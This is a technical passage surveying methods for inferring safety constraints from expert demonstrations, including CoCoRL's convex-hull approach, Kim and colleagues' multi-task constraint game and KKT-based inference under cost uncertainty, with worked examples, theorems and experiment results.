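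When rewards, like costs, are weighted sums of the features, a best safe policy lies at a corner (a vertex) of the true safe set. The new car can do as well as possible if an earlier driver has demonstrated the corner that is best for the new car's reward. Let $P(v)$ be the chance that corner $v$ is best for a random reward. The chance that $v$ is best for the new car's reward but not for the reward of any of $k$ earlier drivers is $P(v)(1-P(v))^k$. The sum of these chances over all corners is an upper bound on the chance that the new car does worse than it could have.

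Suppose there are at most $V$ corners and we want this total to be no more than $\delta$. It is enough to keep each term at or below $\delta/V$. Corners with $P(v)\le\delta/V$ satisfy this without any data, because the new reward so rarely favors them. For the rest, $(1-P(v))^k$ is at most $(1-\delta/V)^k$, which falls to $\delta/V$ once

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/V)}{\ln(1-\delta/V)}.$$

With $V = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99\approx 458.2$. So 459 demonstrations give at least a 90% chance that the new car can drive as well as the true constraints allow.

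The argument requires more demonstrations than necessary because it bounds $P(v)$ by 1 for the common corners, even though a common corner is unlikely to stay undemonstrated for long. The product $P(v)(1-P(v))^k$ is largest when $P(v)$ is $1/(k+1)$, and using that maximum for all ten corners lowers the requirement to 37 demonstrations. If the ten corners are equally popular, 22 are enough.

The number of corners matters more than this slack. If the true safe set is a box, with a separate range for each feature, it has $2^d$ corners. Theorem 3 then calls for 146 demonstrations with two features, 810 with four and about 95,000 with ten. Other shapes can have fewer corners, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Lindner and colleagues also needed more demonstrations in their experiments when there were more features. An observer who adds features to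 be sure of capturing every possible constraint therefore needs more data.

Real drivers aren't exactly optimal, and Lindner and colleagues prove a separate convergence result for demonstrators who are nearly optimal. The drivers still have to be somewhat close to optimal. If they all stay far below the limits out of habit, the hull never reaches those limits, and the new car will stay far below them too.

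### Tests on grids and at an intersection

The first experiments use grids of 10 by 10 cells. Twenty cells are goals that can carry a reward, and constraints limit how often the agent may visit ten others. The discount factor is 0.9, the features are occupancies, and the results cover 100 random seeds. During the demonstrations, a random move replaces the agent's chosen one 20% of the time. Lindner and colleagues test the inferred constraints in the original setting, with new goals, and on a grid without random moves.

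The CoCoRL paper compares its method with three adaptations of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because no existing method inferred constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards. The first infers a reward for each demonstrator, averages them and adds the average to the new reward. Averaging is meant to cancel out the demonstrators' different goals and leave a penalty for whatever they all avoid. The second splits each demonstrator's reward into an individual part and a shared penalty, and fits both at once. The third is given the demonstrators' true rewards, which CoCoRL is not, and only has to find the shared penalty.

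CoCoRL's policies stayed safe on the grids, and in the original setting their return approached the highest the true constraints allow as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning often violated the constraints and often performed poorly. More data wouldn't necessarily have helped, since two propositions in the same paper show that a fixed penalty can fail to enforce a constraint even when the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly.

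The second set of experiments used a driving simulation of a car approaching an intersection. The researchers learned constraints from cars turning left and right, then applied them to a car going straight. In another test, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers, and the new car had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL again produced safe policies, while the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often did not.

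When the planner finds no policy that satisfies the inferred constraints, CoCoRL falls back on standing still. This happens easily with few demonstrators. With four features, the hull of four or fewer drivers has no volume, so a new policy would have to match some mixture of them exactly. A car that doesn't move commits no violations in the simulator but makes no progress, so the safety results mean little unless they are read together with the returns.

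Lindner and colleagues also consider an idealized imitation learner, which copies drivers without the errors a real one would make. Perfect copying is safe in the original setting for the same reason that mixtures are. But if every observed driver turns left or right, the learner has no one to copy when it needs to go straight, and a habit that is safe among defensive drivers may be unsafe among aggressive ones.

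### Whether the learner can do anything new

Researchers disagree about how far CoCoRL goes beyond copying. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) call it elegant but object that it makes the learner "replay previous expert behavior", so it can't meaningfully generalize and may be "extremely suboptimal" on a new task.

This is right for some choices of features. A weighted sum of features is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner of this hull is a demonstrator. So if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, CoCoRL can't do better by mixing demonstrators than by copying the best one. Suppose a new driver gains 1 from each percentage point of speeding and 2 from each point of tailgating. Within the triangle of Ana, Ben and Cleo, he can earn at most 20, which he gets by driving exactly like Ben or Cleo.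 If the true limits are 20% for speeding and 10% for tailgating, each applied separately, he could have earned 40. The same problem arises in the grids, where the features are occupancies and every reward attached to cells is a weighted sum of them. With new goals and unchanged dynamics, CoCoRL can do no better there than the old demonstrator who best suits the new goals.

For the intersection, by contrast, Lindner and colleagues build the hull from only four features, all of which measure costs. A feature for going straight would have been 0 for every demonstrator, because they all turned. Every point in the hull would then also have had 0 for that feature, and no car that went straight could have been inside it. Without such a feature, a car may go straight as long as its four cost averages match some mixture of the turning cars' averages. The hull allows this new behavior because the researchers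 knew beforehand which features the constraints could depend on.

Corollary 1 completes the answer to Kim and colleagues by showing that a learner that leaves the hull must either risk breaking the true constraints or know something that the demonstrations don't contain. Kim and colleagues' own method relies on such knowledge. They assume that the observer knows the reward for every task and has a set of candidate constraints that includes the true one. These assumptions let them prove that the learned policy performs well, which CoCoRL's safety theorem doesn't cover. If an engineer knows in advance that the rules limit speeding and tailgating separately, the candidate set excludes the city with the two-to-one trade-off, and Ben's and Cleo's driving together is enough to show that a policy at $(15, 5)$ is safe.

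Both approaches therefore depend on prior knowledge, in the form of a list of features for CoCoRL and a list of candidates for Kim and colleagues' method. Omissions from either list harm the results. For example, if the rules also forbid blocking the intersection and no feature measures it, a policy can lie well inside CoCoRL's hull and still block the intersection on every trip.

### Why new traffic falls outside the theorem

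Lindner and colleagues' safety theorem concerns a single CMDP, in which the new car faces the same dynamics as the demonstrators did. Their results for aggressive traffic and for the grid without random moves are experimental. On its simplest reading, the theorem means that copying a randomly chosen safe driver is safe, but this can be false when the dynamics change. Ben's habit of pulling out into a small gap may be safe only because other drivers brake for him, so a car that copies it could cause a collision where they don't.

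Part of the proof still holds. Suppose the planner calculates the new policy's feature expectations in the new traffic, and they lie in the old hull. If the costs are still the same weighted sums of the same features, and the thresholds haven't changed, then the inequality for mixtures applies as before and the policy is safe. Researchers can make these conditions true in a simulator, but they have to assume them on a real road.

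The assumption about features is the hardest to be sure of. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* observes that arguments for transferring what an agent has learned often require features that don't depend on the system's dynamics. For example, a city's real rule might be not to slide past a stop line, while the observer's feature records whether a driver starts to brake less than 30 meters before it. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with firm braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 14 meters, so drivers who never brake late never cross the line. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the same car needs 96 meters. A policy that always starts to brake at 30 meters still scores perfectly on the feature and lies in the hull, but it slides through the intersection. A feature that recorded whether the car crossed the line would have carried over to ice.

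Even with good features, a suitable policy may not exist. Some sides of the hull come from the old dynamics, not from any rule. If random moves pushed every demonstrator on a grid into some limited cell at least 1% of the time, the hull of their occupancies excludes any policy that goes there less often. When the random moves stop, an agent could avoid the cell completely, but that policy would count as unproven. In traffic, aggressive drivers may instead leave so little room that every policy that crosses the intersection has more close encounters than any demonstrator had. The planner then has only its fallback, standing still. That has to be safe under the new dynamics too, and the demonstrations can't establish this if no demonstrator ever stopped in front of an aggressive driver.

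## Maze walls learned from ten tasks with known rewards

Kim and colleagues rely on known task rewards and a list of candidate constraints, whereas CoCoRL relies on a list of features. Their experts do several tasks in one environment with the same dynamics and constraint, so only the rewards differ.

Suppose the courier who avoids one cell of the yard also delivers to a door in the far corner. She walks through the corner on those trips, so it must be open. On the way to a third door, cutting through the avoided cell would save her 40 steps, but she still goes around. If a penalty explains her behavior, it must be at least 40, whereas her first route only showed that it was at least 4. New tasks can thus show that a place she previously had no reason to visit is open, and give stronger evidence that a place she avoids is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* had already posed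 the problem of a constraint shared across tasks, using the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

### A game between learners and a constraint

Write $J(\pi,r)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ expects over an episode of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi,c)$ for its total cost. Task $k$ has a known reward $r^k$ and an expert policy $\pi_E^k$. Kim and colleagues set up a game in which one player per task chooses a policy $\pi^k$ and a further player chooses the constraint $c$:

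$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\ r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\ r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

Each bracket is the expert's score minus the learner's, where a score is reward minus $\lambda^k$ times cost. A learner reduces this difference by earning more reward than the expert or incurring less cost. The constraint player increases it by assigning costs to things that learners do and experts don't.

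The tasks share the constraint $c$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, because one penalty can't enforce a limit in every task. For the agent who may choose $a_2$ at most three quarters of the time, the matching penalty rises from 0.90 to 3.90 if $a_2$ is worth 5 instead of 2. If the penalty stayed at 0.90 when $a_2$ is worth 5, the agent would choose it 98% of the time. With a penalty of 3.90 when $a_2$ is worth 2, the agent would choose it only 13% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that one of the CoCoRL paper's negative results about fixed penalties doesn't apply to their method, because it uses separate multipliers. With a single task, $\lambda c$ is just a learned penalty, so the game closely resembles ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

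The algorithm first discards every candidate constraint under which some expert's total cost is above zero. It then trains a policy for each task to maximize reward under the current constraint. To do this, it alternates between running ordinary reinforcement learning on $r^k-\lambda^k c$ and adjusting $\lambda^k$, raising it while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below.

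Next, the constraint player picks the candidate for which the learners' cost exceeds the experts' by the most, averaged over all tasks and all rounds so far. A regularizer keeps the choice from changing sharply between rounds. Averaging over past rounds also helps, because a player that responded only to the latest policies might close one shortcut, then reopen it when the learners moved to a second and it closed that one. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

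### As safe as the expert

Theorem 3.1 in Kim and colleagues' paper covers the version with one task, where the limit on the learner's cost is whatever the expert's cost comes to under the current candidate. If $c^*$ is the true constraint, some constraint in the sequence leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, which measures how much better the player would have done, per step of an episode, by playing the best fixed candidate from the start. Standard algorithms drive this regret to zero as the number of rounds grows.

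The expert's policy always satisfies the limit, so the best policy within the limit earns at least as much reward as the expert's.

To show safety, suppose the constraint player had chosen $c^*$ in every round. Its average payoff would have been the learners' average excess cost, which is the amount by which their true cost exceeded the expert's. By the definition of regret, this is at most $\bar\epsilon T$ more than the payoff the player actually received. That payoff was never positive, because each learner obeyed the constraint it faced. The learners' average excess cost is therefore at most $\bar\epsilon T$, and at least one learner must do as well as the average.

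The theorem doesn't identify the good round, and the observer can't find it by measuring the true cost. An agent could avoid the problem by picking one of the learned policies at random before each episode, since the bound holds for their average.

This argument holds even if the learned constraint doesn't resemble the true one. If the courier's shortcut has several cells that her other routes don't use, a constraint that closes the wrong one still produces a policy as safe and as quick as hers. Kim and colleagues accept this, and call constraint recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so if the expert sometimes breaks the rule, the learner may break it just as often.

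### One unknown number

The first experiments use a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earns reward for moving in the positive $x$ direction. One constraint limits its speed to 0.75. The other requires $0.5x-y\le0$, which keeps the ant on one side of a sloping line. The researchers trained experts under each constraint and recorded 20 trajectories.

Kim and colleagues compared the game with a version of the method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, which fits the constraint once instead of in rounds. The original method samples uniformly from all trajectories that earn more than the expert's. This is impractical for episodes of more than 1,000 steps, so they searched over policies instead. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether it helps to keep updating the learner. The table shows averages over three seeds, with rewards and true costs relative to the expert's.

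| Constraint | Method | Error in learned limit | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Single fit | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Single fit | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By round 10, the game had found both limits almost exactly, but there was very little to find. The learned speed constraint could only be a linear function of speed, so the algorithm was looking for one number. An expert who wants to go as fast as possible but goes no faster than 0.75 reveals that number in a single task. For the position constraint, the algorithm likewise had to find only the slope of a line.

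When the researchers added random noise to the experts' actions, the game no longer recovered the exact limits, but its policies earned more reward than the experts and were just as safe. This agrees with Theorem 3.1, which requires the expert to be safe enough to be worth matching, but not optimal.

### Ten goals in one maze

In the multi-task experiment, the ant has to cross a maze divided into 10 by 10 cells, 36 of which are walls. It starts at the top left or bottom left, and each of the ten tasks has its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The ant can walk through walls, but every step inside one has a cost of 1. To cross without entering a wall, it has to pass below one wall and then above another. It can then reach the lower goals only by walking down the last column.

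The constraint is now a neural network that scores positions and could represent almost any pattern of walls. The researchers trained it to give high scores where learners went and low scores where experts went, then marked a cell as a wall if its average score was above 0.5. They compared a network trained on one task, two ways of combining ten networks trained separately, and one network trained on all ten tasks. Every map marks all 36 real wall cells, so the maps differ only in how many of the 64 open cells they block.

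| Data behind the map | Open cells marked as walls | Goals marked as walls |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate networks, average score | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate networks, highest score | 33 | 10 |
| One network, all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

Demonstrations of one task leave most of the last column unvisited, and the network marks most of that column as blocked. This is another example of a flexible learner being too cautious. The resulting map would make seven of the ten tasks impossible.

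Averaging fails because networks without expert data for a cell can outweigh those with it. Only the four experts with the lowest goals enter the seventh cell from the top of the last column. The other six networks have no expert data there, and if they score it as a wall, the average does too. The averaged map does block the column from that cell down. Taking the highest score is worse, because a single network without data for a cell can then create a wall there.

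A single network trained on all the data handles this evidence correctly, because an expert who crosses a cell in any task lowers that cell's score for every task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies a similar rule in a likelihood method for experts with different preferences. It groups the experts by behavior and bans a state only if the ban makes every group's demonstrations more likely. Sharing data across tasks also helps when the unknown is a reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the rewards for all tasks are mixtures of a few shared components, so one task's data can fill in for states that another task never visits.

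With the pooled data, Kim and colleagues' policies matched the experts in reward and violations across all ten tasks after a single round, without training in the real maze. The researchers made the control problem easier by giving the ant a route planner and a separate controller for moving in each of the four directions. They also weighted all data equally when training the constraint, instead of using the multipliers, and found that this worked well enough.

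The experiment doesn't test generalization to new tasks, because the learner had demonstrations for every goal it was tested on. An accurate map here also doesn't imply accurate maps elsewhere. The network has no training data for cells that neither learners nor experts visit, so it has to extrapolate from the surrounding cells. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later adopted the multi-task method to train functions that a controller can use to keep a system out of unsafe states.

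### Can enough experts determine the constraint?

Kim and colleagues also look for conditions under which demonstrations would determine the constraint itself. Their Lemma 3.2 assumes as many experts as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its own reward and each meeting the constraint exactly. It also assumes that every expert's occupancy measure lies in the relative interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, away from its edges, and that none is a mixture of the others. They claim that $c^*$ is then the only nonzero vector, up to scaling, that is orthogonal to all the differences between the experts' occupancy measures.

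The true cost is certainly orthogonal to those differences. If two experts have the same average cost, then $c^*\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)=0$. But so is every potential-shaping term. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's notation, with $\nu_0$ for the distribution of starting states, every occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations $(E-\gamma P)^\top\mu=(1-\gamma)\nu_0$. Subtracting the equations for two experts gives

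$$(E-\gamma P)^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)=0.$$

The columns of $E-\gamma P$ span the space of shaping terms, which has one dimension per state. With $n$ states, at least $n+1$ independent directions therefore fit the data, unless $c^*$ is itself a shaping term. In that case $c^*$ gives every policy the same cost and restricts nothing. On a grid with 36 cells and 4 actions, the lemma requires 144 experts for a single direction to remain, but at least 37 independent directions still fit the data.

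The courier with the toll tunnel is a small example of the problem. She takes the street on 13% of her trips, the park path on 37% and the tunnel on 50%, which is her limit. A colleague with the same limit prefers the street to the park, so the colleague's split is 37%, 13% and 50%. The difference between their splits is proportional to $(1,-1,0)$, which is orthogonal to both the true cost, $(0,0,1)$, and a shaping term, $(1,1,1)$. The lemma requires three experts, one per route, but all splits with the tunnel at exactly 50% lie on one line. Of any three distinct points on a line, the middle one is a mixture of the other two, so the lemma's conditions can't hold here.

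Two couriers are enough to identify the cost up to scaling and shaping, which is the most that can be learned from such data. In general this takes $nm-n$ experts, where $m$ is the number of actions, or 108 on the grid. The differences between the experts must also be as varied as the constraint allows. The lemma requires that no expert be a mixture of the others, but this doesn't ensure enough variety. For example, no corner of an octagon is a mixture of the other seven, yet the differences between the corners span only two dimensions.

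The leftover shaping doesn't affect the constraint in new tasks with the same dynamics and starting distribution, provided the threshold shifts with it. For example, a cost of 1 for the street, 1 for the park and 2 for the tunnel, with an average of at most 1.5, is the same rule as using the tunnel on at most half of all trips. Scaling also leaves the sign of the cost undetermined, and the wrong sign would forbid the safe policies and allow the unsafe ones. The known rewards determine the sign, because an expert limited by a constraint could earn more only with unsafe policies.

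The relative interior condition causes a separate problem, because an expert satisfies it only by taking every action at least occasionally in every reachable state. An expert who obeys a hard ban never takes the forbidden actions, so the lemma can't apply to the maze walls.

It hardly applies to expected-cost constraints either if the experts are optimal and have no entropy bonus. By Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5, such an expert can lie in the relative interior only if its reward is a shaping term plus a nonnegative multiple of the constraint's cost. Because the objective is linear, an optimal expert that can move in both directions along the constraint gains nothing by moving, so all policies that meet the constraint exactly earn the same reward. The expert could gain only from more of whatever the constraint limits. For example, such a courier would care about using the tunnel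 but be indifferent between the street and the park.

All the experts in the lemma would then have essentially the same task and differ only in how they break ties, although Kim and colleagues introduce the lemma to explain why diverse tasks help. Entropy regularization solves this part of the problem but does not address shaping. It keeps the optimal occupancy measure in the relative interior for any reward, as long as the constraint permits some use of every action, so experts with truly different tasks can satisfy the condition.

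Kim and colleagues call the conditions strong and consider identifiability too strong a goal. A learner doesn't need to know the cost of places where no task will take it.

### New tasks from the same source

Their more modest alternative assumes that tasks are independent draws from some distribution. Theorem 3.5 states that, with enough observed tasks, some constraint in the sequence does well on average over new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

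$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,c^*)-J(\pi_E^\tau,c^*)\big]\le(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)\,T,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,r^\tau)-J(\pi_E^\tau,r^\tau)\big]\ge-2\epsilon\,T,$$

where $\pi^\tau$ is the policy trained for a new task $\tau$ under the learned constraint, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of observed tasks grows.

The bound on reward depends on how often new experts would violate the learned constraint. If a new expert's policy satisfies it, a learner restricted by that constraint can earn at least as much as the expert. The algorithm keeps only constraints that every observed expert satisfies, so with enough tasks, few new experts will violate them. A false wall can remain, but probably only in places that few tasks lead to. The safety bound extends the regret argument of Theorem 3.1 and adds an allowance for the finite number of tasks observed.

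The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. An observer who allows for any pattern of walls on a grid of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ candidates. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the inequality in the proof then requires about 14,600 tasks. The lemma behind this number also multiplies it by $T^2$, but the theorem doesn't need that factor because its errors are per step. Even with that many tasks, the ant could spend up to 30% more of its time inside walls than the experts do, on top of the regret. In the maze, ten tasks were enough for a perfect map, which is far better than the theorem guarantees.

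An average over tasks can also hide a dangerous one. If one task in a hundred leads the learner to break the rule at every step, the average cost per step rises by only 0.01.

The theorem assumes that the experts satisfy the true constraint on average across tasks, which is too weak for the algorithm. If costs can be negative, one expert may exceed the limit while the others compensate. The algorithm's first step would then discard the true constraint, and the proof's comparison with it would no longer be justified. It is safer to assume that every expert satisfies the constraint.

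### Choosing the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies what a learner could gain by choosing the tasks, which Kim and colleagues take as given. In its model, a person has the same private reward $\theta_*$ in every task, covering things like health, money and moral principles, and each task adds a known reward $R$. The person acts optimally for $\theta_*+R$. Rewards depend only on the state, and each entry of $\theta_*$ lies between −1 and 1.

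If the learner may design both the environment and the task reward, it can find $\theta_*$ by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or leave for a reference state worth 0. The person stays in state $s$ only if $\theta_*(s)+R(s)\ge0$. Each demonstration shows whether the person stays or leaves in every state, and the learner then adjusts each $R(s)$ to halve the range of possible values for $\theta_*(s)$. Finding every entry of $\theta_*$ to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, however many states there are, and seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

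When someone else chooses the tasks, possibly to make things as hard as they can, the learner may never find $\theta_*$, but it can limit its mistakes. It keeps an ellipsoid of possible values and acts as if the center were correct. The person gives a demonstration only if the learner's policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. Each such demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. Since a small region around $\theta_*$ always survives, the number of mistakes is at most

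$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

which is of order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is one less than the number of states. For 36 states and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 13,800. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

They also consider a learner that can choose task rewards but not the environment, and here they find a problem that Lemma 3.2 does not account for. If some combination of state rewards has the same total under every policy, no choice of tasks will reveal how much of that combination $\theta_*$ contains.

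In this model, the shared part of the reward is a penalty that a task can outweigh, so the binary search can also test for bans. A learner could keep raising the courier's reward for entering the closed cell. If she eventually enters, the cell carries a penalty rather than a ban, and the size of the penalty lies between the last two rewards offered. If she never enters, the search ends at the lowest value the model allows, which shows only that no reward offered was large enough.

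The constraint game errs in the other direction when the demonstrator has a penalty. Suppose the courier would walk up to 5 extra steps to avoid the cell, so she goes around it on most deliveries but cuts through on the one where that saves 40 steps. If the learner considers only walls that no one may enter, that one trip rules out a wall at the cell. The learner will then cut through on every delivery, even when that saves only 4 steps and she would have gone around.

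## Reward and constraint both unknown: evidence from optimality conditions

A courier who goes around a cell on most deliveries, but cuts through it when that saves 40 steps, faces a penalty for entering the cell rather than a ban. The observer can tell because the number of steps saved by cutting through varies between deliveries. A smaller problem shows how much this kind of variation can reveal, and what the observer can no longer learn when they must also infer what the demonstrator wants.

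An agent picks a number $x$ to minimize $(x-g)^2/2$, where $g$ is its goal, but $x$ may not exceed 1. With a goal of 2, it picks 1. A second agent has no bound, but its loss includes a linear penalty $wx$, so it picks $g-w$. If its goal is also 2 and the weight $w$ is 1, it picks 1 too. With any other goal, the two agents pick different numbers, as the table shows. The last column adds a third agent, which has a penalty of 5 per unit, but only for the amount by which $x$ exceeds 1.

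| Goal | Bound at 1 | Linear penalty, weight 1 | Penalty only beyond 1, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Stopping at the same place for several goals is evidence for a bound and rules out the linear penalty, but it doesn't rule out the third agent. Moving slightly past $x=1$ gains this agent $g-1$ per unit and adds a penalty of $w$ per unit, so it behaves as if it had a bound for every goal up to $1+w$. If the weight is 5, for example, only a goal above 6 reveals that the agent has no bound. No finite goal rules out every weight.

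If the penalty instead started gradually, as $9(x-1)^2/2$ beyond 1, the agent would pick 1.1 for a goal of 2 and 1.2 for a goal of 3. A fixed stopping place therefore suggests either a bound or a penalty that starts abruptly.

So far the observer has known the goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal and sees the agent pick 1 can explain the choice more simply by assuming that the goal is 1 and there is no bound.

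### What a stopping point reveals

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, are the general form of this reasoning. Suppose an agent minimizes a loss $\ell(x)$ subject to $h(x)\le0$. If no small permitted change would reduce its loss, then under mild technical conditions there is a multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$h(x)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,h(x)=0,\qquad \nabla\ell(x)+\lambda\nabla h(x)=0.$$

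The first condition means the agent obeys the constraint. The second and third mean the constraint can push the agent only toward the permitted side, and only when the agent is at the boundary. The last, stationarity, means this push exactly balances the agent's incentive to go further.

In the example, $h(x)=x-1$ and the stationarity condition is $(x-g)+\lambda=0$. The bounded agent's multiplier is 0 for a goal of 0.5, 1 for a goal of 2 and 2 for a goal of 3. The linear penalty gives the same equation with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 for every goal. With the penalty that starts at $x=1$, $\lambda$ can vary at the boundary, but only between 0 and $w$. Trying different goals can therefore show whether $\lambda$ adjusts, and how far.

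At a single boundary point, the observer learns only that the reward and constraint gradients cancel. If both are unknown, the observer can't tell from that point which part of the balance comes from the reward and which from the constraint. Both gradients could even be zero, in which case the demonstrator is indifferent to its position. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) notes that stationarity is the only KKT condition that changes when the cost is also unknown.

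When the cost is known, an observer can learn a lot about a constraint from the states on its boundary. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) considers linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost and linear constraints of the form $c\cdot x\le d$. If the state has $n$ dimensions and the observer knows $d$, then $n$ linearly independent boundary states determine $c$. If $d$ is also unknown, they determine $c$ and $d$ up to scale, which is enough because $2x\le2$ and $x\le1$ are the same constraint. The observer must also know how many constraints there are and which states are on the boundary. Observers rarely know this, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adds one constraint at a time, choosing each to reduce the total violation of the KKT conditions.

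A demonstration that never touches a constraint's boundary shows only that the places it visits are allowed. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore choose where each demonstration starts and ends. They take the contact points seen so far, and the direction of the constraint at each one, and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its uncertainty. They draw a plausible constraint from this model, find the point on its boundary where the model's uncertainty is greatest, and place a start and a goal so that a short path between them should touch the boundary there. In simulations and on a robot arm with seven joints, this recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. The method assumes a known cost based on the squared length of each step, and it locates a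 boundary without testing whether that boundary is a constraint or an abrupt penalty.

### Safe, unsafe or undetermined

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) allows both the cost and the constraint to be unknown. The observer knows the dynamics and specifies a family of possible constraints, such as boxes with unknown sides, and a family of possible costs, such as weighted sums of squared movements with unknown weights. An algorithm looks for combinations of constraint, cost and multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions for every demonstration.

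Many combinations of reward and constraint may fit the observed behavior. The method can test whether a single place is safe without choosing among them. It first requires the place to be safe and looks for a combination that fits. If none exists, the place is guaranteed unsafe. It then requires the place to be unsafe, and if no combination fits, the place is guaranteed safe. If some combination fits in each case, the place is undetermined.

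The guarantee holds because the true constraint and cost satisfy the KKT conditions. They are therefore among the combinations that fit, so anything all those combinations agree on must be true. A robot that stays in the guaranteed safe region is safe, much as a CoCoRL policy is safe inside its hull. If the robot can't reach its goal that way, it can still avoid the guaranteed unsafe region, but its safety is then not guaranteed.

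A three-point path shows what the test can and can't establish. A walker goes from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ with one stop, and her cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps. Stopping at $(1,0)$ gives the minimum cost of 2, but she stops at $(1,1)$, where the cost is 4. The gradient of her cost there is $(0,4)$, so stopping lower would reduce it, and something must be in the way. An obstacle with its top edge at height 1 explains this with a multiplier of 4.

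But the obstacle could be very thin. The KKT conditions concern only small changes to a path, and a line with no thickness would block those just as well as a building. Chou and colleagues give an example like this, in which the method can't guarantee that any region is safe or unsafe. An observer who assumes the walker compared every possible route learns more, because the stop at $(1,0)$ must then be unsafe too. But people often don't compare every route. If the walker goes left around a hedge without knowing about a shorter path on the right, an observer who assumes the walker took the best possible route will infer that the path on the right is closed.

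More demonstrations can remove the ambiguity about thickness. In another of Chou and colleagues' examples, two demonstrations pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Two separate lines would explain both demonstrations, but if the observer knows that the obstacle is a single box, the method recovers the whole box.

### How an unknown cost can hide a constraint

Suppose the observer of the three-point path doesn't know whether the walker prefers short steps or long ones, but knows that she can't take a step longer than $\sqrt2$. If she wants to walk as far as possible, stopping at $(1,1)$ is optimal, because both steps are as long as they can be. The gradient of her cost is then $(0,-4)$. The two step limits contribute $(2,2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so a multiplier of 1 for each balances the gradient, and no obstacle is needed to explain the stop. If she prefers short steps, the step limits can't explain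 it, since their multipliers would have to be $-1$.

Chou and colleagues tested two families of costs on the demonstrations that had revealed the whole box. The first had only two unknown weights, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, but each could be anywhere from −5 to 5. The method learned nothing, because a preference for long paths could explain the demonstrations without a box. The second family had 20 unknown weights, all positive, and the method again recovered the whole box. The result therefore depended much less on the number of unknown weights than on whether any cost in the family could explain the detour without a box.

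The method can tell reward from constraint because it assumes that the demonstrator's cost belongs to a family that can't produce the same behavior as the constraint. In the second family, costs depend only on how the walker moves, not on where she is, so a detour around a place has to come from a constraint. If her cost included a penalty of $w$ for each unit by which her stop was below height 1, any $w$ of at least 4 would keep her at $(1,1)$ even with no obstacle. The method would then label a place "guaranteed unsafe" when she only dislikes it.

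The larger experiments also rely on this assumption. In one, a simulated quadrotor had to avoid buildings and obey limits on its controls, tilt and rotation speed. The method had to infer 23 constraint parameters from six synthetic demonstrations. The true cost gave each kind of movement a weight of 1, but the method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each weight. It still handled the buildings better than Chou and colleagues' earlier approach, which samples lower-cost paths that are presumed unsafe, even though that approach was given the exact cost. All the allowed weights were positive and applied to changes in position or rotation speed, so the uncertainty was of the harmless kind.

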